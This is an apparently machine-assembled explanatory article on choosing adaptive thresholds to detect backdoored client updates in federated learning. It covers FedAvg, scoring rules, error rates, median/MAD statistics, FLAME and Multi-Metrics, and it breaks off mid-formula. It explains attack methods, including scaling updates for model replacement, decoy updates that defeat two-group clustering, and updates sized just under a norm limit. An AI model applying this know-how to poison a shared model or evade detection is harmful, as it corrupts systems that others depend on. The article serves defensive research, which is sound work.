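# Adaptive thresholds for detecting backdoors in federated learning

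## How federated training works and what a detection threshold decides

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre. Each participating device or organisation is called a client. A central server coordinates the clients and receives only their changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

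Keeping each client's training data local helps privacy, but it means the server cannot see how a client produced the model update it sent. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output the attacker chose when a certain feature is present. Many defences score each update by how unusual it looks and discard any that score beyond a threshold.

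### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the current weights, $w_t$, picks some clients at random and sends them the model. Each client trains its copy on its own data, typically for a few passes, and sends back the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received. That difference is the client's update, $\Delta_k$. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and moves the model by the result:

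$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total across the clients in the round. McMahan and colleagues called the procedure federated averaging, or FedAvg.

The server cannot verify $n_k$, so a malicious client could exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, gives every update the same weight, which is $1/m$ in a round with $m$ clients.

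Research experiments are small compared with real deployments. The *BackFed* set-up draws 10 of 100 clients per round for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 100 of 83,293 for predicting the next word in Reddit posts. According to Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, training on real phones might involve ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 in each round. At that scale most clients are selected once or never, so the server can rarely use a client's past behaviour and has to evaluate the update itself.

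### Backdoors and the reason to enlarge an update

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example that later papers repeat. The attacker wants an image classifier to label green cars as birds and everything else correctly, so the malicious client trains on ordinary images mixed with green cars labelled "bird". The green paint is the trigger, the feature that sets off the hidden behaviour. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of backdoor semantic because it uses a natural feature of the input. In an artificial backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger, such as a white square in the corner of the picture.

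Two numbers describe the outcome of a backdoor attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker wants both to be high, since a model that does noticeably worse on ordinary inputs may never go into use. When main-task accuracy stays high, testing the model on ordinary inputs will not expose the backdoor.

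Averaging weakens a malicious client's update. In a round of 20 equally weighted clients, a malicious client that only trains on its mislabelled green cars moves the model one twentieth as far as its update would alone, and honest updates in later rounds erase even that change. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues had one malicious client train on poisoned data for one round, without otherwise manipulating its update, the backdoor did not take hold.

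The remedy, from the attacker's side, is to multiply. Suppose each update counts for a share $s$ of the average, and the attacker has trained a backdoored model with weights $X$. Once training has nearly converged, the honest updates point in many directions and roughly cancel, which leaves

$$w_{t+1} \approx w_t + s\,\Delta_{\text{malicious}}$$

In model replacement, an attacker whose update has weight $s$ in the average sends $\Delta_{\text{malicious}} = (X - w_t)/s$, which changes the shared model from $w_t$ to approximately $X$, the attacker's chosen model. In a plain average over 20 clients, the attacker multiplies the difference $X - w_t$ by 20. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker's share was one hundredth, so the factor was 100. A single malicious update raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting the main task. On word prediction,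 factors below 100 also gave high backdoor accuracy, so an attacker who accepts partial replacement can send a less conspicuous update.

Multiplying an update by 100 makes it 100 times as long, and the server can measure that length. The length is the update's Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

An anomaly score is a number that measures how unusual an update, or a group of updates, looks to the server. The simplest score is the update's length. The angle between one update and the others is also common, and multiplying an update by a positive number doesn't change that angle. If a score is beyond the threshold, the server rejects the update or reduces its weight. Sun and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which the server ignores every update longer than some number $M$.

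Any such rule misses some malicious updates and flags some honest ones. The true positive rate is the share of malicious updates that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates that it flags. In an invented round with 18 honest clients and 2 malicious ones, a detector that flags 1 malicious update and 3 honest ones has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of about 17%. Three of the four updates the server discards are honest, which is easy to overlook when a paper reports only the rates.

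Where higher scores mean more suspicion, lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate falls. How steeply each rises depends on the defence, and a small change can have a large effect. In *FedSurrogate* (2026), a defence that compares clients on the few layers most likely to carry a backdoor, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 cut the false positive rate by 76% with no loss of true positives. *FedSurrogate* also reports that an older detector, FedGrad, caught 1.0% of the malicious updates in an attack called Neurotoxin while flagging 98 to 100% of the honest ones. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because FedGrad's scores ranked honest clients as more suspicious than malicious ones.

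A high detection rate does not guarantee a low ASR, because detection rates describe updates rather than the resulting model. A detector that catches 95% of malicious updates may leave a clean model or a fully backdoored one, depending on how strongly each missed update affects it. *FedSurrogate* attributes its low ASR partly to the weakness of the occasional malicious update it misses, which later rounds then dilute. Under model replacement, one missed update is enough to implant the backdoor.

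All of this assumes that the server can read individual updates. Because these updates leak information about a client's data, some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that the server then cannot score individual updates unless the anomaly check is built into the protocol, and they considered doing so securely and efficiently an open problem.

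### Honest updates that look unusual

A detection threshold is hard to place because honest updates often differ from one another. They differ because clients train on different data, which pushes the weights in different directions and by different amounts. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Data across phones are non-IID because each phone holds one person's messages and photographs, which do not represent the population.

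Researchers either use data with natural divisions, such as handwriting sorted by writer, or simulate differences between clients by splitting each class unevenly among them. A parameter of the Dirichlet distribution sets how uneven the split is, with smaller values giving more skew. Dao and colleagues found that different papers used values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which is a reason to check this setting before comparing false positive rates between papers.

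Honest clients can submit very inaccurate models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues continued training an image classifier that had already reached 91% accuracy and tracked 100 honest clients for 100 rounds. Of these, 28 submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A server that rejected inaccurate models would have discarded those submissions, and the researchers expected this to make the shared model worse.

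A malicious update may look ordinary. In a test in *Coward* (2025), one client trained a backdoor with a pixel trigger alongside honest clients, some of which had large and very lopsided datasets. The malicious client's updates were slightly shorter than most of the honest ones, so a length threshold low enough to catch it would also have rejected most of the honest updates.

False positives are also unevenly distributed. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which presents a detector called FedMAST, reports an overall false positive rate of 13.5% across six experiments, but a rate of 69.2% for five of the data slices. Those slices accounted for 6.5% of honest clients' appearances and 33.2% of their rejections. The overall rate therefore hides the fact that a few clients are mostly excluded. If their data are distinctive, the model loses examples that it cannot easily get elsewhere.

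### Why one fixed number fails

The average length of honest updates also fell in later training rounds on the three datasets plotted in *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021). A model that already fits the data well needs little correction. A length limit that suits an early round is therefore loose in later ones.

In this invented example, twenty clients with equal weights take part in each round. One is malicious and sends the longest update the threshold allows. The server set the threshold at 5 based on round 10.

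| | Round 10 | Round 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of honest update lengths | 2.0 to 4.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Average honest length | 3.0 | 0.35 |
| Fixed threshold | 5 | 5 |
| Distance the malicious update moves the model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Most that the 19 honest updates could move it together | 2.85 | 0.33 |

The last row assumes that all the honest updates point the same way, which they never quite do. In round 10, the malicious client has less than a tenth of the honest clients' combined influence. By round 400, it has three quarters as much influence as they do, although the threshold has not changed and the detector has flagged nobody. Setting the threshold at 0.6 to suit round 400 would have made the server reject every honest update in round 10.

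The loosening also comes near convergence, when backdoor attacks tend to be more effective. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same word-prediction backdoor at different stages of training. It soon disappeared if they planted it in the very early rounds, while large shared corrections were still overwriting the weights, but it tended to last if they planted it near convergence. Model replacement also works better near convergence because the honest updates cancel more completely.

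A fixed limit on update length also does not carry over from one task to another. In *FTA* (2023), honest updates at round 10 had a length of about 1.2 on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, but only 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The lengths also fluctuate when training starts from scratch, so lowering the limit on a preset schedule is not a safe alternative.

Fixed limits sometimes work. On handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues found that 90% of honest updates stayed below a length of 2 in most rounds. They used norm clipping, which shrinks longer updates to a set limit, and found that a limit of 3 suppressed the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not suppress it. They could compare limits because they had planted the backdoor themselves and could measure its success at each setting. Someone running a real federation does not know the trigger and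 so cannot tune the limit this way, and Sun and colleagues left open how to learn the right value. FedDAB, the defence in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), still filters updates with two fixed thresholds, then clips the rest to a length that it recomputes every round.

### What "adaptive" can mean

An adaptive threshold is one that the server recomputes during training. The term covers three quite different mechanisms, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses.

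A current-round threshold is calculated from the updates that have just arrived. Nguyen and colleagues use the median length of all updates in the round as their clipping limit, so the limit falls as honest updates shrink. As long as most clients are honest, the median cannot exceed the length of the longest honest update. In the invented example, a rejection limit of twice the average honest length would be 6 in round 10 and 0.7 in round 400. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "adaptive" to describe rescaling updates according to the current round's dispersion.

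A history-based threshold is calculated from scores in earlier rounds, called the baseline window. For example, it might be the average score over the last 50 rounds plus a margin. It is steadier than a threshold based on 20 updates, but it depends on what the server allowed into the window.

An attack-triggered threshold changes when the server sees signs of an attack, such as a run of flagged updates or a suspicious result when it tests the model. Current-round and history-based thresholds depend only on the statistics of the updates, regardless of who sent them. They would tighten in much the same way over a training run with no attacker, and they may loosen when a few honest clients with unusual data are in the same round. A malicious client whose scores match those of honest clients does not cause them to change.

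An adaptive attacker knows or learns something about the defence and shapes updates to pass it. Fenaux and colleagues define the extreme case, an adversary who knows the aggregation rule, its parameters and every honest update in the round before sending anything. Whether a threshold moves is independent of whether anyone has tested it against an adaptive attacker. Sun and colleagues used a fixed limit but assumed that the attacker knew its exact value and would send updates just inside it. A threshold that follows the median every round may have been tested only against attackers who did not know about it.

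## Choosing what to measure and how many errors to accept

A threshold separates malicious updates from honest ones only if their scores differ. If both groups' scores follow the same distribution, the true positive rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold. Recomputing the threshold helps when honest scores drift during training, as update lengths do. But in any one round, an adaptive threshold can do no better than the best possible threshold for that score.

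*MARS* (2025) tested its detector with different distance measures, keeping everything else the same. Against the CerP attack on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 35% of malicious updates with Euclidean distance and 32.5% with cosine distance. In both cases it flagged more than half of the honest updates, which is worse than flagging clients at random. With Wasserstein distance, which ignores the order of the values it compares, it caught every malicious update and flagged no honest ones, and the ASR fell from above 80% to 10%. The test covered only one attack on one dataset, and Wasserstein distance suits the values this detector compares, so the result is not a reason to prefer it everywhere.

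### Length, direction and distance

Update length is the easiest score to compute, since the server needs no data and no other client's update. The server can even check length without being able to read individual updates. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes two protocols, RoFL and ACORN, in which a client proves that its hidden update stays within a length limit.

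Measuring the length of updates detects model replacement, in which the attacker multiplies a malicious update, but it misses malicious updates of ordinary length. In *Coward*'s test, honest clients were more likely to look malicious if their updates were longer and more variable.

Cosine distance compares the directions of two updates, $u$ and $v$:

$$d_{\cos}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

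The cosine distance between two updates is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. *FedSurrogate* uses it because the lengths of honest clients' updates vary with how much data each client holds. A server that relies on cosine distance needs a separate limit on update length to catch model replacement.

The server must also decide which update directions are suspicious. Many detectors flag updates that point away from the average. FoolsGold, an older defence, flags clients whose updates are too alike, on the assumption that clients under one attacker's control push the model the same way. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) note that a single malicious client can evade FoolsGold.

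An update's direction becomes less informative late in training. *Secure-CHG* (2026) explains that as honest updates cancel, their average shrinks towards zero and its direction becomes mostly noise. About half of the honest updates then point away from the average, and a malicious update that imitates random noise is about as likely to do the same. The argument covers a limiting case and assumes that an attacker can hide a working backdoor in such an update. If it holds, direction is least useful near convergence, when backdoors last longest.

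Detectors also measure the Euclidean distance between updates. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) describes this as a measure of magnitude, in contrast to cosine distance, but it depends on direction too:

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the updates. The aggregation rule Krum keeps only the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. It relies on honest updates forming a dense cluster. With non-IID data, an honest client with rare examples may send an update far from all the others, while colluding malicious clients may send updates that are close together.

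### Parts of the model and its behaviour

A backdoor may change only a few layers, and a score computed over the whole update mixes that change with millions of ordinary weights. In *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) split each update into small fragments and count how many are outliers. The server must still estimate how many clients are malicious, and it removes that many of the highest-scoring clients. If it estimates two, it removes two honest clients in every round without an attack.

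Zhang and colleagues score each client's model by how it responds to clean examples:

1. The server runs 100 examples from each class through the model.
2. For every pair of examples, it computes the cosine distance between the model's two outputs. The resulting table describes how the model groups and separates the examples.
3. It compares these tables between clients and flags a client whose table is isolated from its neighbours' tables.

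With non-IID data, this produced an average false positive rate of 1.6% and missed 0.6% of malicious clients across five datasets. The conditions were favourable because there were only 10 clients, the data split was mild (a Dirichlet value of 0.9), and the server's examples came from the same datasets as the clients' data.

The detector BaFFLe checks accuracy on held-out data, which is simpler but can miss backdoors that preserve accuracy. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead train each submitted model to do worse on clean images and measure its response. Their detector needs only 10 clean images, and across six attacks it was nearly as robust as methods that use much larger sets. However, repeated probing alters the running averages stored in some vision models, which can distort the measurement.

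The detector in *Coward* does not need data resembling the clients' own. Before sending out the model, the server uses images unrelated to the task to plant a harmless backdoor, called a watermark. A new backdoor tends to suppress an earlier one, so the server suspects clients whose models have lost the watermark. The drawback is that the server must alter the model that every client receives.

For servers that need clean data, Fenaux and colleagues suggest getting it from a trusted client, public data or users who opt in. They consider 1% to 4% of the total training data reasonable, since a server with much more could train a model without the clients. A sample that small may contain nothing like the data of the most unusual honest clients.

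| Score | What it detects | What it can miss | What the server needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update length | Updates multiplied to dominate the average | Malicious updates of ordinary length | Individual updates, or proofs of their length |
| Direction | Updates that point an unusual way | Multiplication, and malicious updates aligned with honest ones | Individual updates and a reference direction |
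| Distance to other updates | Isolated updates | Malicious updates near honest ones or near each other | All individual updates in the round |
| Layers or fragments | Changes concentrated in part of the model | Changes spread thinly across it | Individual updates |
| Responses to clean examples | Models that group examples unusually | Backdoors that barely affect ordinary inputs | Individual models and representative clean data |
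| Held-out accuracy | Attacks that harm the main task | Backdoors that preserve accuracy | Labelled clean data; the combined model is enough |

Some evidence supports combining scores. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) studied backdoors outside federated learning and compared how conspicuous they were by different measures. Measures based on a model's weights and measures based on its internal features had a rank correlation of only 0.35, and excluding weak attacks lowered it to 0.29. A backdoor that looks ordinary on one measure may therefore stand out on another.

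Requiring several scores to agree reduces false positives less than it would if their errors were independent. If three scores each flag 5% of honest updates independently, about 14% of honest updates get at least one flag, but only 0.7% get two or more. FedMAST, the detector in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, uses a two-out-of-three rule alongside other checks, and its overall false positive rate was still 13.5%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a client with unusual data may send an update that differs from the others in length, direction and individual layers at once.

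### Admission and damage in a water-treatment study

Nijsse and colleagues compared seven aggregation rules on recordings from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant used for security research. Ten clients, three of them malicious, trained a shared model to flag abnormal sensor readings. The malicious clients trained on fabricated readings or replayed attack recordings so that the model would accept certain attacks as normal.

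The study measures targeted recall, the share of readings from the chosen attacks that the model flags. It has no attack success rate (ASR) because it concerns fabricated training data with no planted trigger. The table gives results from three runs of each of four data attacks.

| Rule | Treatment of updates | Malicious updates admitted | Targeted recall lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
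| FedAvg | Averages them all | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Median | Takes the median value of each weight | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks long updates | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values of each weight | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| FoolsGold | Penalises clients with similar updates | 82% and 100% (two of the attacks) | 4.0 and 6.0 |
| FLTrust | Favours updates that agree with one from clean server data | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
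| Krum | Keeps one update | 0% | 9.2 |

These losses are large relative to the starting point. Over 20 runs, targeted recall averaged 19.8% with only honest clients and 13.3% when attackers replayed old recordings under FedAvg. The model's overall detection score did not fall, so an operator watching only that score would not have noticed the drop in targeted recall.

The share of malicious updates admitted is a poor predictor of the damage. Trimmed mean admitted a third of them and the median admitted all of them, yet the two lost about the same amount of recall in three of the four attacks. Krum admitted none and lost the most recall. Nijsse and colleagues attribute Krum's loss to its reliance on a single client's update, which makes the result depend on which honest client it chooses.

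FLTrust did best, but its clean data came from the same plant as the clients' data, which made that data about as representative as a server could get. The result also rests on only three runs. In the 20-run experiment, FLTrust admitted 22% of the malicious updates under replay.

The researchers' own proposal scores the training data instead of the update. It tests whether readings obey physical rules, such as water flowing when a pump is on, and excludes a client if more than 1% of its rows break a rule. Clients can prove compliance without revealing the readings. The workable range was narrow. At a threshold of 0.5%, the test rejected an honest client whose rate was 0.51%, and at 2% it admitted nearly every batch that the attacker had adjusted to fit the rules. No threshold helps against a client that trains on honest data and then tampers with its update, because the data pass the test.

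### How errors add up over a training run

Suppose 20 clients take part in each round, one of them malicious, and the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average, it flags 0.95 malicious updates and $19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$ honest ones per round, so half of the updates it flags are honest. Over 500 rounds, it misses about 25 malicious updates.

Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious. If a fraction $p$ of all updates is malicious, then

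$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detector is unchanged.

| Average over 500 rounds | Malicious client in every round | Malicious client in one round in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates sent | 500 | 50 |
| Malicious updates that pass | 25 | 2.5 |
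| Honest updates sent | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Honest updates flagged | 475 | 497.5 |
| Share of flags on honest clients | 50% | 91% |

Benchmarks can hide this difference. Dao and colleagues calculate precision only in rounds with malicious clients, which would give 50% in both columns. They report the false positive rate in attack-free rounds separately. To predict results on a real server, a reader needs both numbers and a guess at how often attackers appear.

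How many errors to accept depends on how much harm each kind does. With one malicious client in every round, a rule that raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate by one percentage point catches five more malicious updates over 500 rounds and rejects 95 more honest ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed malicious update does more than 19 times the harm of a lost honest one. If the attacker appears in only one round in ten, it must do more than 199 times the harm. Stopping a model replacement attack might justify rejecting that many honest updates, but stopping a weak malicious update would not.

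The detector needs a true positive rate of 99.8% to let through, on average, only one malicious update in 500. This calculation assumes that every malicious update has the same chance of passing. An attacker who finds a kind of update that passes can keep using it, and the true positive rate measured on other attacks is then a poor predictor of how many malicious updates get through.

### What a threshold sweep can settle

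*FedSurrogate* reaches that 99.8% in the sweep used to choose its threshold, which ran on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The defence first sorts clients into trusted and suspect groups, then rescues suspects whose score is at or below a cut-off. The cut-off is the suspects' median score, capped at a maximum the operator sets. The sweep tried maximums from 0.1 to 0.5, and a higher maximum lets the defence rescue more suspects.

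Raising the maximum from 0.3 to 0.4 produced the 76% drop in false positives mentioned earlier, to 3.7%, without lowering the true positive rate. With 16 honest clients, the number wrongly flagged in each round falls from about 2.5 to 0.6. The true positive rate began to fall at 0.5, so the researchers chose 0.4. Anyone reusing 0.4 should check the published code first, because the paper describes the score as high for honest clients, but its rule clears suspected clients with low scores.

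A sweep like this finds the gap between honest scores and those of the attacks tested. A different attack may produce scores inside that gap, and different client data may move the honest scores. Error rates varied widely in *FedSurrogate*'s other results. The false positive rate was about 1% on handwritten digits. For the three attacks in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, it was between 5.2% and 9.1%, higher than the 3.7% in the sweep. Against an attack that poisons only a few critical layers, it rose to 16.4% and the true positive rate fell to 95.5%. When 45% of clients were malicious, the ASR reached 75%.

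An operator can estimate the false positive rate without knowing the attack if some rounds contain only honest clients with typical data. Estimating the true positive rate requires malicious updates, which the operator can get only from attacks they already know how to run. The operator can therefore reasonably set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate, but the true positive rate for new attacks remains unknown.

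### Which honest clients a detector rejects

An average false positive rate of 5% could mean that the server rejects one in 20 updates from every honest client, or that it rejects every update from one honest client in 20. Non-IID data produces something closer to the second case, because the same clients look unusual each time. FedMAST had a false positive rate of 69.2% on five data slices and, as the published shares imply, just under 10% on the others. The server therefore used about 31% of the updates from those five slices and 90% of the rest, which cut the five slices' influence to roughly a third of what it would have been if the server had treated all slices equally.

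The people behind such clients may write in a less common language or have a rare medical condition. They are harmed first, because the shared model learns little from their data and is likely to work less well for them. If examples like theirs are a small part of the test set, overall accuracy may barely fall, so an operator has to measure accuracy separately for rare classes or groups. Measuring false positives for each client requires identifiers that persist between rounds, which FedMAST assumes but a very large federation may not have.

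Rejecting many honest updates also lowers overall accuracy. In *FedSurrogate*'s tests, FLAME flagged about 32% of honest updates, and its accuracy was 6.8 percentage points lower than that of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and 13 points lower on CIFAR-100. Some of that loss may come from the noise that FLAME adds to the model.

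## Setting the threshold from the current round's updates

To set a threshold from the current round, the server finds a typical score for that round's updates, measures how far scores usually are from it, and flags updates whose scores are much further away. Both calculations include the scores of malicious updates, so the server needs statistics that a few extreme scores cannot shift much.

### Counting from the median

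A common choice is the median together with the median absolute deviation (MAD). To get the MAD, the server takes each score's distance from the median, then finds the median of those distances. It flags an update with score $x_i$ if

$$\frac{x_i - m}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} > c$$

where $m$ is the median score and $c$ is a cut-off that the operator chooses. The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal the standard deviation when scores follow a normal distribution, so $c$ roughly counts standard deviations. *XFED* (2026), a paper on attacks against federated learning, repeats a recommendation from the statistics literature to set $c$ at 3.5.

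In an invented round, ten clients score 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 2.4, 6.0 and 6.5. The last two are malicious, and the client at 2.4 is honest but has unusual data. The median is 1.45 and the MAD is 0.30, which puts the threshold at 3.01. The mean is 2.40 and the standard deviation is 1.96. The table also shows the results if the malicious scores are ten times as high.

| Rule | Threshold (malicious scores 6.0 and 6.5) | Flagged | Threshold (malicious scores 60 and 65) | Flagged |
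|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 6.33 | 6.5 only | 62.6 | 65 only |
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 8.29 | Nobody | 87.0 | Nobody |
| Median plus 3.5 scaled MADs | 3.01 | Both | 3.01 | Both |

The mean and standard deviation fail because the malicious scores inflate them. The standard deviation is 0.41 among the eight honest clients, and including the two malicious ones makes it nearly five times as large. Malicious clients that send more extreme updates still avoid detection, because those updates also raise the threshold. If a share $p$ of the updates have the same very high score, they can be at most $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 2 when $p = 0.2$. The median and MAD depend on how many scores are high, but barely on how high those scores are.

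Replacing the mean with the median still leaves a threshold vulnerable to outliers if it uses the standard deviation. AlignIns, the defence in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), divides each score's distance from the median by the standard deviation. If a fifth of the updates share one extreme score, their ratio levels off at 2.5, so a cut-off of 3 would miss them all. When Kim and colleagues tested AlignIns with a fifth of the clients malicious, it kept the ASR below 1% for four attacks. For two others, the ASR averaged 34% because the defence failed in some runs and worked in the rest. The standard deviation may have caused these failures, but Kim and colleagues did not trace them to it.

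The operator still has to choose $c$. With $c = 2$, the threshold in the example falls to 2.34, and the server rejects the honest client that scored 2.4. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) uses a cut-off of 2 to screen training labels, on the grounds that a point beyond it has over a 95% probability of being an outlier. This misreads the statistic, because if honest scores are normal, just under 5% of them lie above 2 or below −2. That is a false positive rate, which does not determine the share of points beyond the cut-off that are outliers.

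Kim and colleagues chose their cut-off by running their detector with honest clients only and taking the value that 2% of scores exceeded, which was 2.03 (a normal distribution would give 2.05). With this cut-off, on CIFAR-100 with four malicious clients among 20, the detector had a true positive rate of 95.2% and a false positive rate of 1.65%, close to the 2% target. The mean ASR over six attacks was 0.53%. When they moved the detector to CIFAR-10 and a different network without recalibrating anything, the mean ASR was 26%. Other settings could have contributed to this as well as the cut-off. Still, a threshold that adapts to each round's scores does not automatically adapt to a new model or dataset, because $c$ stays at the value the operator chose.

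The formula above flags only high scores, but for some measures the server has to look for scores that are too low. In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) found that malicious clients' models often varied less than honest ones in their internal responses to a small set of examples. Their explanation is that a backdoor has to work reliably round after round, which makes the models that carry it unusually consistent.

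Malicious updates can also make one another look normal. Zhang and colleagues score clients by their isolation, and removing the most isolated malicious clients raises the scores of those that remain. Their server therefore removes clients in passes, starting with those whose scores exceed a high preset threshold. In each later pass, it picks out likely malicious clients among the rest and uses their average score as the new threshold. A minimum distance between clients is meant to stop the process once only honest clients are left, since the server would otherwise keep removing them.

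### FLAME: a majority cluster and a median length

FLAME, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, uses each round's updates to set one limit on their direction and another on their length, then adds noise to the combined model.

To filter clients by direction, FLAME's server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients and passes the results to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying in dense regions. The server accepts only a cluster that contains more than half of the clients, so there can be at most one, and it rejects every client outside it. How far a client can be from the others and still be accepted depends on how tightly the majority is packed in that round, not on a maximum distance set in advance.

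Some older defences split the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This rejects honest clients whenever there is no attack. An attacker can also exploit it by submitting a few wildly abnormal updates as decoys, which form the smaller group and leave the backdoored updates in the larger one with those from honest clients. FLAME treats each update outside the majority as a separate outlier, so decoys do not protect the backdoored updates.

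Nguyen and colleagues rely on cosine distance being unaffected when an update is multiplied by a constant. But their pseudocode computes the distances between the clients' whole models, and multiplying an update changes the direction of the whole model. Anyone implementing this should check whether their code computes distances between updates or between whole models.

The server clips every accepted update to $S_t$, the median length of all the round's updates, including the rejected ones. AlignIns and FedDAB, the defence in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, use the median of the accepted updates only. Suppose that six of 20 clients are malicious, and that a poor filter accepts all six along with five honest ones. If the malicious updates are the longest, one of them sets the limit when the median is taken over the 11 accepted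 updates. The median over all 20 would still fall among the honest lengths.

Finally, the server adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$ to every weight, so the noise shrinks as honest updates shrink. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for images and word prediction and to 0.01 for network traffic. Even with such small values, the noise adds up across the weights. In their CIFAR-10 model, which has about 2.7 million weights, the noise vector is about 1.6 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows ($0.001 \times \sqrt{2{,}700{,}000} \approx 1.6$).

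FLAME derives $\lambda$ from differential privacy, a framework in which a single record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Protection usually requires a small $\varepsilon$, but FLAME's is 3,705 for images, which makes the factor too large for the guarantee to have practical force. Its proof of how direction and length affect the noise requirement covers only linear models. The case for FLAME therefore rests on its experiments.

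One of those experiments shows how the three steps depend on each other. The task was to detect attacks in traffic from household devices, and 40 of the 100 clients were malicious. Each cell gives the ASR, then main-task accuracy.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Noise only | Noise and clustering | Noise, clustering and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
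| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that ruined the model. With clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough and did not reduce accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the moving length limit with fixed ones on the same traffic data. A fixed limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but also reduced main-task accuracy to zero. A fixed limit of 10 let the ASR reach 100% once at least 35% of each malicious client's data was poisoned. The median kept the ASR at zero and accuracy high throughout. This is direct evidence for recomputing the limit, but it doesn't show how well a carefully chosen fixed limit between 0.5 and 10 would have done.

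FLAME's filter is much less accurate than its ASR figures suggest. Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" of 22% for word prediction on Reddit posts, 24% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on network traffic, but they define this rate as precision, the share of rejected updates that were malicious. More than three quarters of the updates that FLAME rejected on Reddit and CIFAR-10 came from honest clients. On CIFAR-10, about 14% of the updates it accepted were malicious, yet the ASR was zero. The designers intended the filter to remove only the most harmful updates and left the rest to clipping and noise.

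CLIP-Fed, the defence in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), uses the same majority-cluster rule after compressing the models to fewer dimensions. Its designers accept that the cluster may still contain some malicious models, which matters to anyone who uses the filter by itself.

### Multi-Metrics: keeping a fixed share

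Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, start from the problem that an attacker can satisfy any single measure. Their defence, usually called Multi-Metrics, uses three. For each client the server computes the Euclidean length of the update, its Manhattan length (the sum of the absolute weight changes) and the cosine similarity between the client's model and the shared one. On each measure, it then adds up the differences between that client's value and everybody else's. This gives each client three totals, $x_i$, which the server combines into one score:

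$$\delta_i = \sqrt{x_i^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,x_i}$$

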